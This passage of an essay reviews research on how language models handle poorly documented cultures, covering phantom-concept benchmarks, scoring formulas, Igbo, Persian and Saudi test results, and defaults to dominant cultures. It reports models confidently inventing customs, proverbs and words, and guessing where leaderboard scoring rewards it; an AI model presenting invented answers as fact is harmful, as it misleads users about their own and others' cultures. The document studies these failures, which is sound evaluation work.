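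An abstention can also contain inventions. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found that 23 made specific claims about related matters. Of those 23, 11 (17.2 per cent of the 64) included claims that were false or referred to things that do not exist. Qwen 3 8B, for example, replied that no "Delta Air train crash" appeared to be well documented, then brought up a derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta in 2017. In a cultural test, a model might say it does not know a certain kola rite, then describe another that it has made up. Graders should record such inventions separately.

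### A phantom test for a culture

PhantomBench's concepts are in English, and its method does not transfer easily to a poorly documented culture. If an English medical term is missing from Dolma, that is reasonable evidence that the term does not exist, but it would be almost no evidence for a village ceremony, since real ceremonies are missing too. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that some of their concepts may exist without appearing in the corpus, or may have come into use after it ends in 2023.

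People from the culture therefore have to confirm that the items are fake. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) did this in *FFE-HALLU* for 200 invented Persian idioms and proverbs. Some replace a key word in a real saying, and others keep its form but distort its meaning. GPT-4o drafted the rest, either by imitating the structure of Persian proverbs or by including rituals, occupations and historical figures. Two native speakers checked that none of the sayings appeared in dictionaries or in natural use, and a third helped settle disagreements. Most of the six models tested, all from 2024 or 2025, could not reliably tell convincing fakes from real sayings, though GPT-4.1 did relatively well.

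Hosseini and colleagues asked about each saying twice, once whether it was fake and once whether it was real. A model that tends to say yes would pass on the first wording and fail on the second. But every saying in this part of the test was invented, so a model that called all Persian proverbs fake would get full marks. This part should therefore include real sayings too.

An Igbo version would need invented names that sound Igbo. The vowels in an Igbo word normally come from only one of two sets, so a name made by splicing words at random could look wrong to any speaker. Readers from several Igbo areas should check each invented rite, since one village may practise a rite that another has never heard of. A name might still match that of a ceremony its keepers do not discuss, so the team should drop any item that makes a reader hesitate. The team should also keep some items unpublished,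 because an invented rite that enters a later training corpus can no longer test how a model responds to a gap in its data.

The controls should match the phantoms in language and form. If the phantoms are in Igbo and the controls in English, a model may decline more phantoms only because it reads Igbo badly. One should also run the test both with and without web search. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial models to abstain, probably because it finds nothing about the invented concept. Search may also find nothing about a real Igbo custom, and the model might then decline a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

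### Judging and scoring the answers

Deciding whether a model abstained is fairly easy, and Jung and Gonen found that their automated judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Deciding whether an account of a ritual is true is harder. The automated judge that Uzor and colleagues tried was unreliable at this, so the judges should be people from the community. At least two should grade the same answers separately, without knowing which model wrote them. Uzor and colleagues hid the models' names but had only one human judge, so we can't tell whether others would share that person's opinions.

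The judges label each open answer as correct, confabulated, default or abstained. A workable rule for telling defaults from confabulations is that an answer counts as a default only if the judge can name the better-documented culture it fits. By this rule, the story of the five founding clans is a confabulation, and describing the kola nut as a mere snack is a default. If a question names no culture, such as "What is a typical breakfast dish?", asking which country the user means does not count as abstaining. Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, recommend that models acknowledge the ambiguity in such cases.

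The counts give four scores:

- Accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)
- Default share = defaults ÷ wrong answers
- Selectivity = percentage of phantoms declined − percentage of controls declined

This hallucination rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, among the questions it does not answer correctly. Wrong answers here include both confabulations and defaults, so the rate differs from the one Jung and Gonen use.

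Suppose a model gets 200 questions about Igbo customs. It answers 60 correctly, confabulates on 70, gives defaults on 40 and abstains on 30. Its accuracy is 60 ÷ 200, or 30 per cent. The confabulations and defaults add up to 110 wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is those 110 divided by the 140 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 79 per cent. Its default share is 40 ÷ 110, or 36 per cent. If it also declines 45 of 100 phantoms and 5 of 100 controls, its selectivity is 40 points.

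Each score can mislead when read alone. A bolder model with 100 correct answers, 95 wrong ones and 5 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 95 per cent, although it gives fewer wrong answers than the first model. A model that declines everything has a hallucination rate of zero, but its selectivity is also zero. This matters in practice because the three models that abstained most on PhantomBench also tended to abstain more on common concepts. Selectivity can also mislead, because a model that declined 95 phantoms and 55 controls would still score 40 points but be useless for everyday questions. One should therefore report the percentages of both phantoms and controls declined. Because the samples in this example are small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for selectivity runs from about 29 to 51 points.

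The model may have known the answers to some of the 30 questions it declined, and its score on the multiple-choice form gives a rough estimate of how many. Suppose it picks the right option on 15 of them. If it knew *k* of the answers and guessed at random among four options on the rest, then *k* + (30 − *k*) ÷ 4 = 15, so *k* is 10. This estimate is probably too high, because implausible wrong options make the right one easier to guess.

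Empty responses should be recorded separately from wrong answers. In the multiple-choice part of the Igbo test, GPT-OSS 20B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, often reached its output limit before giving an answer. It returned nothing for 60.5 per cent of the items, which were all counted as wrong, but it answered 97 per cent of the others correctly.

Many answers are partly right, and the four labels handle these badly. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues used weighted criteria for their 31 questions about Saudi dialect. Before seeing any model's output, native speakers listed the points that a good answer should contain and gave each one a weight. They later subtracted penalties for errors that the model had introduced:

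score = 100 × (points earned − penalties) ÷ maximum points

For the kola nut, one might give 3 points for procreation, 2 for the blessings it promises and 1 for the name *ọjị ọmụmụ*, and subtract 2 for the five clans. An answer that mentions both procreation and the five clans would score 100 × (3 − 2) ÷ 6, or 17 per cent. An answer that mentions only the five clans would score −33 per cent, which is worse than the zero for "I don't know".

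The Saudi test is also one of the few to include models from 2026. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 averaged between 43 and 53 per cent. Of the 466 errors, 37.3 per cent were misleading or unclear framing, such as explaining a warm colloquial expression in the wrong register, and only 11.2 per cent were fabrications. A test that recorded only inventions, defaults and abstentions would have missed many of these errors. The exact shares are uncertain because framing is the category that depends most on a judge's opinion, and the team, from the company Perle, did not measure whether its judges agreed.

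### Whose answer counts as right

All these scores depend on an answer key, and a key for "Nigerian culture" or "Indian culture" may not describe any particular person. Zhou and colleagues found that 36 per cent of 57 papers on culture and language models used nationality as a stand-in for culture. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, criticise the SeaExam test for putting Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label.

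In India, a single national answer key would hide many regional differences. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, asked five people in each of five regions 611 questions about everyday life. They accepted an answer for a region if at least four of the five people gave it. All five regions had an accepted answer for 132 questions, but the answer was the same in every region for only 52 of these (39.4 per cent). For example, the usual gift for new parents was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South and clothes in the East and West. The comparison counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers, so the true level of agreement is probably somewhat higher.

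They also used the regional answers to test whether models default to particular regions of the country. They gave models the answers as options without naming the regions, and adjusted for how often each region's answer was available. All eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose Central Indian answers between 1.25 and 1.46 times as often as expected by chance. A single answer key for the whole country would have marked some of these choices correct. Uzor and colleagues looked for regional differences by telling models to answer as someone from Imo or Ebonyi, two Igbo states. Accuracy barely changed, but the right option was the same for both states, so the test could not have detected regional knowledge.

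People within a region also disagree. Madhusudan and colleagues found no accepted answer in any region for 96 of their questions, and five people are too few to settle most of the others. If 80 per cent of a region's people follow a custom, five random people will fail to produce four matching answers about a quarter of the time. If the region is evenly split between two customs, they will still produce four matching answers 37.5 per cent of the time. The participants also came from an online survey site, so rural Indians and those who do not speak English may well give different answers.

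Uzor and colleagues revised or removed any question on which their reviewers could not agree. This produces an undisputed answer key, but it also removes contested customs, so the test can't show whether a model presents one side's view as everyone's. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend keeping the disagreement as data. The key for the "dumb" kola nut, for instance, could list both accounts of what people do with it, along with who reported each. An answer that gave one account and said that customs vary would get full marks, while one that presented either account as the rule for all Igbo people would lose some.

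### The objection that culture is not a list of facts

Some researchers object to testing culture with questions and answers at all. Zhou and colleagues draw on work in linguistics and anthropology that treats culture as something people continually make and dispute as they interact. They cite an exchange between two Latina high-school students from rival gangs. One asks in Spanish what the other is looking at, and the other tells her not to speak Spanish to her because hers isn't good enough. They are arguing about who counts as Mexican, and the argument reinforces the importance of Spanish, though neither girl states a fact about Mexican culture. It is hard to see what quiz question would capture this. Similarly, a model could know that five lobes promise children and still say something hurtful about it to a childless couple.

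The objection is right about what a good score can show, but it is a much weaker reason to dismiss a bad one. Even if Igbo people disagree about what kola means to them today, the story of the five founding clans is still made up. Zhou and colleagues also want to keep testing. They suggest aiming for *localisation*, which means making a particular application work for a particular group of users. The makers of a recipe app need to know which ingredients can replace others in local cooking. A health chatbot might work better if it avoids guessing a patient's culture, and its makers may find that differences in medical knowledge matter more than nationality. Once the use is clear, developers can more easily decide which facts the model needs and when it should mention them.

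Questions can also describe a situation instead of asking for a definition. In one of the Saudi prompts, a user has just quarrelled with a man who left with a phrase that literally means something like "it will turn out well", and asks whether to relax. The answer depends on the quarrel as much as on the words, since a Saudi blessing can also be a veiled threat. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues scored only the first reply, so their test does not show how a model would respond if a Saudi user said it had misread the situation.

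## Invented answers: causes and evidence

A model that never learned what five lobes mean could reply "I don't know", but in most tests of poorly covered cultures it makes something up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes invented answers to two causes. Pretraining leaves a model unable to tell rare facts from plausible falsehoods, and most of the tests that developers care about afterwards give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. In the paper's opening example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, in January, June and July, but the birthday is in autumn.

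### Why rare facts produce errors

The argument starts from an easier task than writing. Suppose a model has to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, where half are true statements from its training text and half are random but plausible errors. Any language model can do this. One counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it writes is tied to its error rate when it sorts:

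errors in writing ≥ 2 × errors in sorting − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

The two subtracted terms are usually small. There are many more ways to get a fact wrong than right (364 wrong birthdays for every correct one), and pretraining pushes a model's probabilities towards the real frequencies in text, which keeps miscalibration low.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model sorts correct spellings from incorrect ones almost perfectly and rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the corpus doesn't give someone's birthday, the model can do no better than chance at sorting true claims about it from false ones. Its sorting error is then close to one half, which puts the bound close to 1, and nearly any date it writes will be wrong.

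Customs are probably partly predictable. The name of a village rite is about as arbitrary as a birthday, but many peoples have ceremonial objects that stand for children or wealth, so a guess about what a five-lobed kola nut stands for is more likely to be right than a guess about a date. A wrong guess about the nut is also harder to catch, because it resembles many true statements about other objects.

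The theory also gives a rough estimate of how often a model will be wrong. Statisticians use the share of a sample that occurs only once to estimate how much the sample has missed. If thirty of a hundred remarks about Igbo rites occur only once, there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that the next remark will be new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) first used this kind of reasoning to set a minimum rate of invention for language models. In the newer paper's example, if 20 per cent of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. That rate is an average over all birthdays. It would be close to 100 per cent for people the corpus never mentions, and may be similarly high for facts about a poorly documented culture.

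All of this holds even if every sentence in the corpus is true. Real corpora contain mistakes, including visitors' misunderstandings of what they saw, so Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher in practice. But the result covers only pretraining. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, and later training could in principle teach a model to say this whenever it cannot tell true from false.

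### Why scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model has one chance in ten of naming the right meaning for five lobes. A guess then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If the test deducts a point for each error, the same guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.8 points on average, and the model does better to abstain. If the test deducts *L* points for each error, guessing scores better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). This threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of one point, 75 per cent for three and 90 per cent for nine.

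The scoring rule can change which model looks better. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate, but it answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

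The same paper reports an experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. The researchers had each model answer twice, compare its answers and abstain if they conflicted. This safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so they would score lower on an ordinary leaderboard. When the researchers instead stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved the scores at every penalty they tried, including zero.

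The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not nearly enough. Under rules equivalent to losing three or nine points per error, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to decline every question. The experiment shows that strong models guess too readily even when told the penalty for an error. It is weaker evidence that leaderboards caused this, because other parts of training also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes the problem to preference training as well, since the people who choose between answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones.

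### What happens inside the model

Some researchers have looked inside models for the choice between answering and abstaining. Ferrando and colleagues identified features, which are recurring patterns in a model's internal activity, that mark a person or thing in the question as known or unknown. According to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, errors in this kind of recognition can lead a model to invent an answer. The kola nut looks like a risky case because a model can recognize the names "kola nut" and "Igbo" without having learned anything about lobes, so it might treat the subject as known when the fact is missing.

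Nguyen and colleagues studied ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. They tested the models on questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed, along with answerable questions for comparison. Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer, such as "The answer is", and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure". A positive result means the model leans towards answering. This margin matched what the models then did in 97.6 per cent of cases.

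The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some internal information about which questions they couldn't answer. But it was still positive for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B.

To find the responsible components, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the model and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They trained them once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. Gates that resisted the pressure belonged to components that affect the decision, typically about 5 per cent of the total. The components that push towards an answer tend to be in the model's early layers. Most of the push towards abstention comes in the last fifth of the layers, where it is often too weak to reverse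 the earlier push towards an answer. Strengthening the components that favour answering tenfold almost eliminated false abstentions, but even when the researchers strengthened those that favour abstention a thousandfold, the models still leaned towards an answer on many of the unanswerable questions.

This would explain how a model can contain signs of its own ignorance and still produce the story of the five clans. Nguyen and colleagues also showed that the information is usable, by training a small classifier to use these components to decide when to abstain. Its decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own, and false abstentions fell from 32 to about 13 per cent. But a question that nobody can answer is different from one about an obscure custom. Many Igbo people could explain the five-lobed nut, and the study excluded wrong answers to answerable questions.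 It remains uncertain whether these small models, let alone the largest ones, have an equally clear signal for gaps in their knowledge of a culture.

### The Igbo results

The fullest evidence on a single culture comes from CAB-Igbo, a 296-question test by Uzor and colleagues that includes the question about five lobes. They tested eight models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. For 59 of the questions, a native Igbo linguist also graded the models' open answers. Each model answered these questions once entirely in English, once in Igbo with English instructions, and once entirely in Igbo. The linguist scored almost all of the 1,416 answers from 0 to 2 for accuracy, depth, language and fit to the situation.

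On these 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0 per cent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, chose correctly 97.2 per cent of the time and explained correctly 26.0 per cent of the time. No other model got above 4.5 per cent on explanations. Even AfriqueQwen 14B, which developers had trained specifically on African languages, invented social labels and gave rituals the wrong meanings. GPT-4o mini received full marks for language on every answer, so fluency did not indicate whether an answer or its explanation was correct.

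When the models answered in English, the linguist judged 93 per cent of the answers to be mainly invented and 4 per cent correct. In Igbo, many answers were too incoherent to be right or wrong. The linguist judged this to be the main problem in 27 per cent of answers when the instructions were in English and 33 per cent when everything was in Igbo. One answer from a small Llama model repeated the same word 166 times. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, wrote fairly fluent Igbo, but its accuracy on the full multiple-choice test fell from 99.0 per cent in English to 46.1 per cent in Igbo.

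The language of the question was not the main problem, however. Six of the eight models already scored close to zero on open questions in English, so their accuracy did not differ significantly in Igbo. Of the other two, Llama 3.1 8B did significantly worse in Igbo, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did better. Gemini's average accuracy score rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when both the instructions and the question were in Igbo. It had evidently learned some Igbo customs that it did not mention in English, much as GPT-4o had learned that pumpkins in Japan are green.

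One possible cause of the gap between choosing and explaining is that the multiple-choice questions were too easy. Most of the models scored above 96 per cent in English, and a wrong option such as dividing everything equally "to promote absolute egalitarianism" is easy to rule out without knowing any Igbo proverbs.

The other possibility is that the grading was severe. GPT-4o mini's average accuracy score implies that about 4 of its 177 answers were fully correct, about 3 earned partial credit and the other 170 or so earned nothing. That is surprisingly little partial credit for a test with some fairly guessable questions. One question in the full set asks for the lesson of a proverb about a child who hangs a bag at the height the child can reach, and a person who knew nothing about Igbo culture could probably get close. Graders had instructions to give the lower score when in doubt. The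 scores for accuracy and depth were also identical for every answer. Uzor and colleagues argue that an answer can't be deep if it is false, but the same pattern could arise if one person scored both from an overall impression.

The 93 per cent figure also depends on how the researchers set up the test. They told the models to give a short explanation without further commentary and never mentioned that a model could decline. The grader had thirteen labels, none of them for abstention. The figure counts only the first label on each answer, but many answers had several labels, and the grader also marked some of these answers as Western defaults. So the result shows how these models respond when they must say something about Igbo customs, and may overstate how often they would invent an answer if free to abstain.

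Uzor and colleagues then had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the other models' answers. Its scores closely matched the linguist's for language quality (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but barely matched for accuracy (0.11). Its average accuracy score was 0.57 out of 2, compared with the linguist's 0.05. The linguist's strictness may explain some of the difference, but Gemini could fully explain only a quarter of the customs itself, so it was poorly equipped to check other models' explanations. Using such a judge to score answers during training would reward fluent inventions.

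### Invented proverbs and invented words

Models still invent sayings in Persian, which has far more text online than Igbo. The test by Hosseini and colleagues includes the 200 fake sayings that models had to identify and two tasks in which they had to supply a real one. In the first task, they had to give a Persian idiom or proverb that expresses a given meaning. In the second, they had to give the Persian equivalent of an English saying. The table shows the percentage of fakes that each model accepted as real, averaged over the two ways of asking, and the percentage of its own answers that were invented.

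| Model | Accepted fake sayings (%) | Invented a saying from a meaning (%) | Invented a saying when translating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 20.5 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.8 | 69.5 | 94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.3 | 42.0 | 62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.8 | 15.0 | 31 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.3 | 39.5 | 76 |

Asking a model whether a proverb is real is a poor way to predict whether it will make one up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the least likely to invent a saying when given a meaning, but it accepted most of the fakes. Qwen3-235B rejected four out of five fakes, but almost everything it produced when it had to translate was invented. The averages also hide large differences between wordings of the question. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63 per cent of the fakes under one wording and 3.5 per cent under the other.

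The inventions can sound convincing. Persian has an idiom about a special thread spun separately for a person who feels superior to everyone else. One model offered "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian idiom. Hosseini and colleagues also counted word-for-word translations of English sayings as inventions, so the figures in the last column are higher than they would be for new coinages alone. As in the Igbo test, the instructions did not include an option to decline. When the researchers asked for a saying that matched a meaning, they told the models to output only the expression.

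Models also invent vocabulary. In *Synthetic Fluency*, Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025) had two ChatGPT models (probably GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) translate English texts about wind turbines, computer chips and synthetic life into Irish. The larger model invented 21 nouns and verbs, and the smaller one invented 52. For "windmill", the smaller model wrote *gaothmhoill*, which joins the Irish words for "wind" and "delay", presumably because *moill* looks like "mill". For Archaea, a group of single-celled organisms, the larger model wrote *Seanríochtaí*, or "old kingdoms".

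The larger model invented fewer words, but 71 per cent of them followed the rules of Irish word formation, compared with 40 per cent of the smaller model's, so a learner of Irish would probably find them harder to recognise as fake. Castilho and colleagues found no official Irish term for a few of the English words and considered the larger model's coinages for them good attempts. A human translator would have had to do roughly the same. The researchers chose technical texts because ordinary news had produced no invented words in a trial run. They also told the models to translate everything except names, and asked again if any English words remained. These instructions ruled out leaving a word in English, which is the nearest thing to abstention in translation.

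With even less text, a model may learn only what a language looks like. In *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation*, Markle, Iranmanesh and Wein (2025) trained small models, not chatbots, to turn diagrams of a sentence's meaning into sentences. The training data included only 371 sentences in Navajo and 256 in Arapaho, two Indigenous languages of North America. On an automatic measure of similarity to the correct sentences, one model scored 0.799 in Navajo and 0.780 in Arapaho, but lower in English, at 0.751. Speakers of Navajo and Arapaho said that its output imitated the written form of their languages fairly well but was ungrammatical nonsense. Their verdict was so clear that the researchers did not run a full human evaluation. A high automatic score can therefore badly mislead a developer who doesn't read the language.

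### Newer models and the Saudi test

In the Saudi dialect test by Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, which used four models from 2026, 11.2 per cent of the errors were fabrications. This figure is not comparable with the 93 per cent in the Igbo test, which is a share of answers. The Saudi judges recorded 52 fabrications in 124 answers, so at most 42 per cent of the answers contained a fabrication, and fewer did if some answers contained several.

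The models also differed a good deal in how often they fabricated. GPT-5.6 did so 6 times in 31 answers, compared with 13 for Kimi K3, 15 for Claude Opus 5 and 18 for Gemini 3.7. But GPT-5.6 also had the most omissions (24) and the worst result on a single question (−45 per cent), and its average score was no better than Kimi K3's. A model that fabricates less can therefore still leave out the important part of an answer, and occasionally be badly wrong.

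The hardest question was about a metaphor from the Hijaz, in western Saudi Arabia, that is literally about dinner. A user says their father used it and asks what he meant. Three of the four models scored below zero on it. Questions about common greetings were among the easiest, as one would expect if coverage in the training data matters.

The two tests can't show how much of the difference comes from newer models. Arabic has far more text online than Igbo, and the Saudi questions were mostly about the meaning of phrases, not the reasons behind rituals. The Saudi team also deliberately chose hard questions. A fair comparison would give the 2026 models the Igbo questions, explicitly allow them to abstain, and use at least two Igbo graders.

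### The case for inventing on purpose

Some scholars think invention can be useful where records are missing, as long as nobody mistakes it for fact. In 2008 Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of African American studies, introduced *critical fabulation*, a way of writing about people whom the archives of slavery leave out. It uses the surviving evidence to imagine what might have happened, without presenting the result as established history. Hartman argued that historians who treat only documented events as real repeat the choices of those who decided whose lives to document.

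Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) propose in *Critical Confabulation* that language models could help with this work, because the archives are enormous and close reading is slow. They tested the idea on an archive of more than 20,000 documents of Black writing. They removed documents that appeared in the training data of OLMo-2, an open model whose corpus the public can search, then chose 156 people whose names were rare or absent in that corpus. For each person, they built a timeline of events from the documents, hid one event and asked models to guess it from the other events and a range of dates. A guess counted as correct if a program rated it similar enough to the hidden event.

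GPT-5-chat had the best result, 59.7 per cent, when given a hint about the kind of event, and most models stayed below 50 per cent. Averaged across models, guesses about a person's role or position were right 44.8 per cent of the time, but guesses about thoughts and opinions only 24.9 per cent. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to restore people's own perspectives, because archives are most likely to omit what people thought and felt. The threshold for "similar enough" came from a single history student's judgements, and a guess can be similar to an event without being true.

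In a real gap there is no hidden event to check against, so a historian could not tell the good guesses from the bad ones. A label could at least warn readers that they are reading a guess, but if someone copies the guess to another web page without the label, a later training corpus may include it as if it were testimony. Sui and colleagues leave for future work both ethical safeguards and a way to track the source of each claim.

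Their proposal is most persuasive for people who died long ago and left almost no trace, because without a careful guess there may be no account of them at all. It is much less persuasive for the five-lobed kola nut, because an Igbo elder could say what the lobes mean. Presenting the five clans as a labelled guess would still be more honest than stating them as fact.

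## Falling back on dominant cultures

When a model falls back on a dominant culture, its answer is usually true of some people, unlike the invented story of the five founding clans. "Open the present and thank your guest" is ordinary advice for a birthday host in much of the English-speaking world, but hosts in Indonesia generally put a present aside and open it later. This kind of wrong answer is harder to catch than an invented one because a reader who looks it up will find plenty of people who follow the custom. The model can substitute a Western custom, a neighbouring people's custom, a vague answer that would fit anyone, or the majority's version of something on which people disagree.

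### Questions that name no culture

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) turned published descriptions of customs in 75 countries into 9,261 everyday scenarios. They asked three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B) for advice on each scenario without naming the country. Between 40 and 52 per cent of the answers matched the custom of the scenario's country. The share was 22 to 26 percentage points higher for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

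The researchers also measured how much naming a country changed a model's internal activity just before it began to answer. Naming the United States changed it least in all three models, so a model given no country was already close to the state it would be in for a question about Americans.

Larger models show the same tendency. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how acceptable behaviours such as flirting or reading a newspaper are in different situations. They had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate each society's ratings, then rate the same 150 scenarios with no society named. In three of the models, the ratings with no society named were closest to the model's own estimates for the United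 States. In the fourth, the United States came second. But when the researchers compared those ratings with the survey responses, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th. The models seem to default to their own estimates of American norms, which only partly match how Americans responded.

The lean toward dominant cultures is weaker in creative writing. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil and no specified culture. They did this 20 times for each of five concepts. Using software that measures similarity in meaning, they checked whether the metaphors for no specified culture were closer to the American ones or to those of each other country, which made 20 comparisons across the five concepts. The American metaphors were significantly closer in six,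 all about time, death or freedom. The Japanese metaphors were closer for success and the Brazilian ones for freedom. The other 12 comparisons, including all four for family, showed no significant difference.

This is evidence against a uniform American default, but the two exceptions are fragile. Both only just passed the usual test of significance, and in 20 comparisons about one would pass by chance. The evidence for an American lean also has a weakness. When Chang and colleagues asked for Indian metaphors about death, 17 of the 20 described a clay pot that shatters and releases the air inside it into the sky. Unmarked metaphors would be far from such a stock image even if nothing about them were American. The study covered only one model and five concepts, so it mainly shows that one shouldn't assume the same default for every subject.

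### When a default is a fair guess

Some questions have no answer that suits everyone. A model that reads a thermometer, for example, has to choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, showed models pictures and asked for temperatures, distances, speeds, room sizes and prices. When asked to guess the user's country without any clues, the models often answered "unknown", but their most common guess was the United States. Even so, they mostly answered in metric units, which Americans don't normally use. The exception was prices, which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always gave in dollars.

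Metric units are a good default because most of the world uses them. Dollars are the wrong currency for most of the world, but the answer names them, so a reader in Lagos can see the assumption and convert the price. Advice to open a birthday present straight away doesn't show which culture it assumes. A default therefore seems reasonable when most of the people likely to ask share the convention, or when the answer makes the assumption visible and a mistake would do little harm. If the question is about what to say at a funeral, the model should name the culture its answer assumes or ask which one the user means.

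A guess is much harder to defend when the conversation contains evidence of where the user lives. Miao and colleagues added clues such as a French shop's name or a French-format phone number. The models could name the country about 80 per cent of the time after one clue and nearly always after two, but they used that country's units much less often. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering largely closed this gap, although smaller models still struggled.

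Units are an easy case because a country usually has one official system. Customs vary within countries, and a person who shops in France may be cooking for American relatives. Miao and colleagues chose units partly because a model that adapts everything to a user's apparent culture can end up stereotyping them. If the question names the culture, as in "What do five lobes mean to the Igbo?", the model doesn't have to guess which culture is meant, and giving another people's answer is an error.

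### A neighbour's custom

A model can avoid Western defaults and still describe the wrong people. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) studied 199 short illustrated stories about living with diabetes. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the stories about the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the amaXhosa of South Africa and the Xichangana community of Mozambique. Nineteen members of these communities marked the details that did or did not fit, then discussed them in groups.

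Kikuyu, Luo and amaXhosa participants independently objected to *sadza*, a maize porridge from Zimbabwe, in model-written stories about their own people. Kenyans eat a very similar porridge but call it *ugali*, so the models had used a foreign name for a plausible food. The finding comes from group discussions, so it shows that the mistake recurs but not how often.

Zimbabwe may not be the dominant culture here, since Kenya has far more people and is probably at least as well documented. A more likely explanation is that documents on a common theme, in this case African food, mention both cultures, as Li and colleagues proposed for Korean neighbours in kimonos. If so, more text about Africa in general might not help, and lists could make things worse.

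The same stories also contained confabulations. In one of them, *umxhentso*, an amaXhosa dance, appeared as something to eat.

Within India, models often replace a regional custom with one known across the whole country. *TALES*, a study of model-written stories set in India, first asked 24 people to read GPT-4 stories about their own regions. One reader noticed that a story about a wedding in Kolkata called the decorative art *rangoli*, a name familiar all over India, when the Bengali word is *alpana*. Another explained that the early-morning music at a temple in Kerala is *sopanam*, not the better-known Carnatic style.

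*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes a similar pattern in what four models write about minority scripts. Web pages cover the sacred uses of Hebrew, Arabic and other well-known scripts at length, but contain little about the everyday uses of obscure ones. The models fill the gap by giving the obscure scripts features of the well-known ones, including sacred meaning.

### Answers that would fit anyone

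A model can also avoid mistakes by leaving out the details. An amaXhosa participant in the study by Ochieng and colleagues called one story "a story anybody from any culture could narrate". Participants in other communities made similar complaints about stories with no obvious errors.

Counting errors can make stories with few cultural details look good. In the main part of *TALES*, 108 annotators from 71 places in India marked the errors in 540 stories by six models, and found at least one error in 88 per cent of the stories. Llama 3.3 70B had the fewest errors per story (3.5), slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.9). But Gemini's stories had an average of 87 references to specific foods, clothes, rituals and the like, while Llama's had only 46. Gemini got 4.5 per cent of these references wrong, compared with 8.6 per cent for Llama, and the annotators found Gemini's stories easier to relate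 to (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3). It is therefore better to report the share of specific details that are wrong, along with the number of details.

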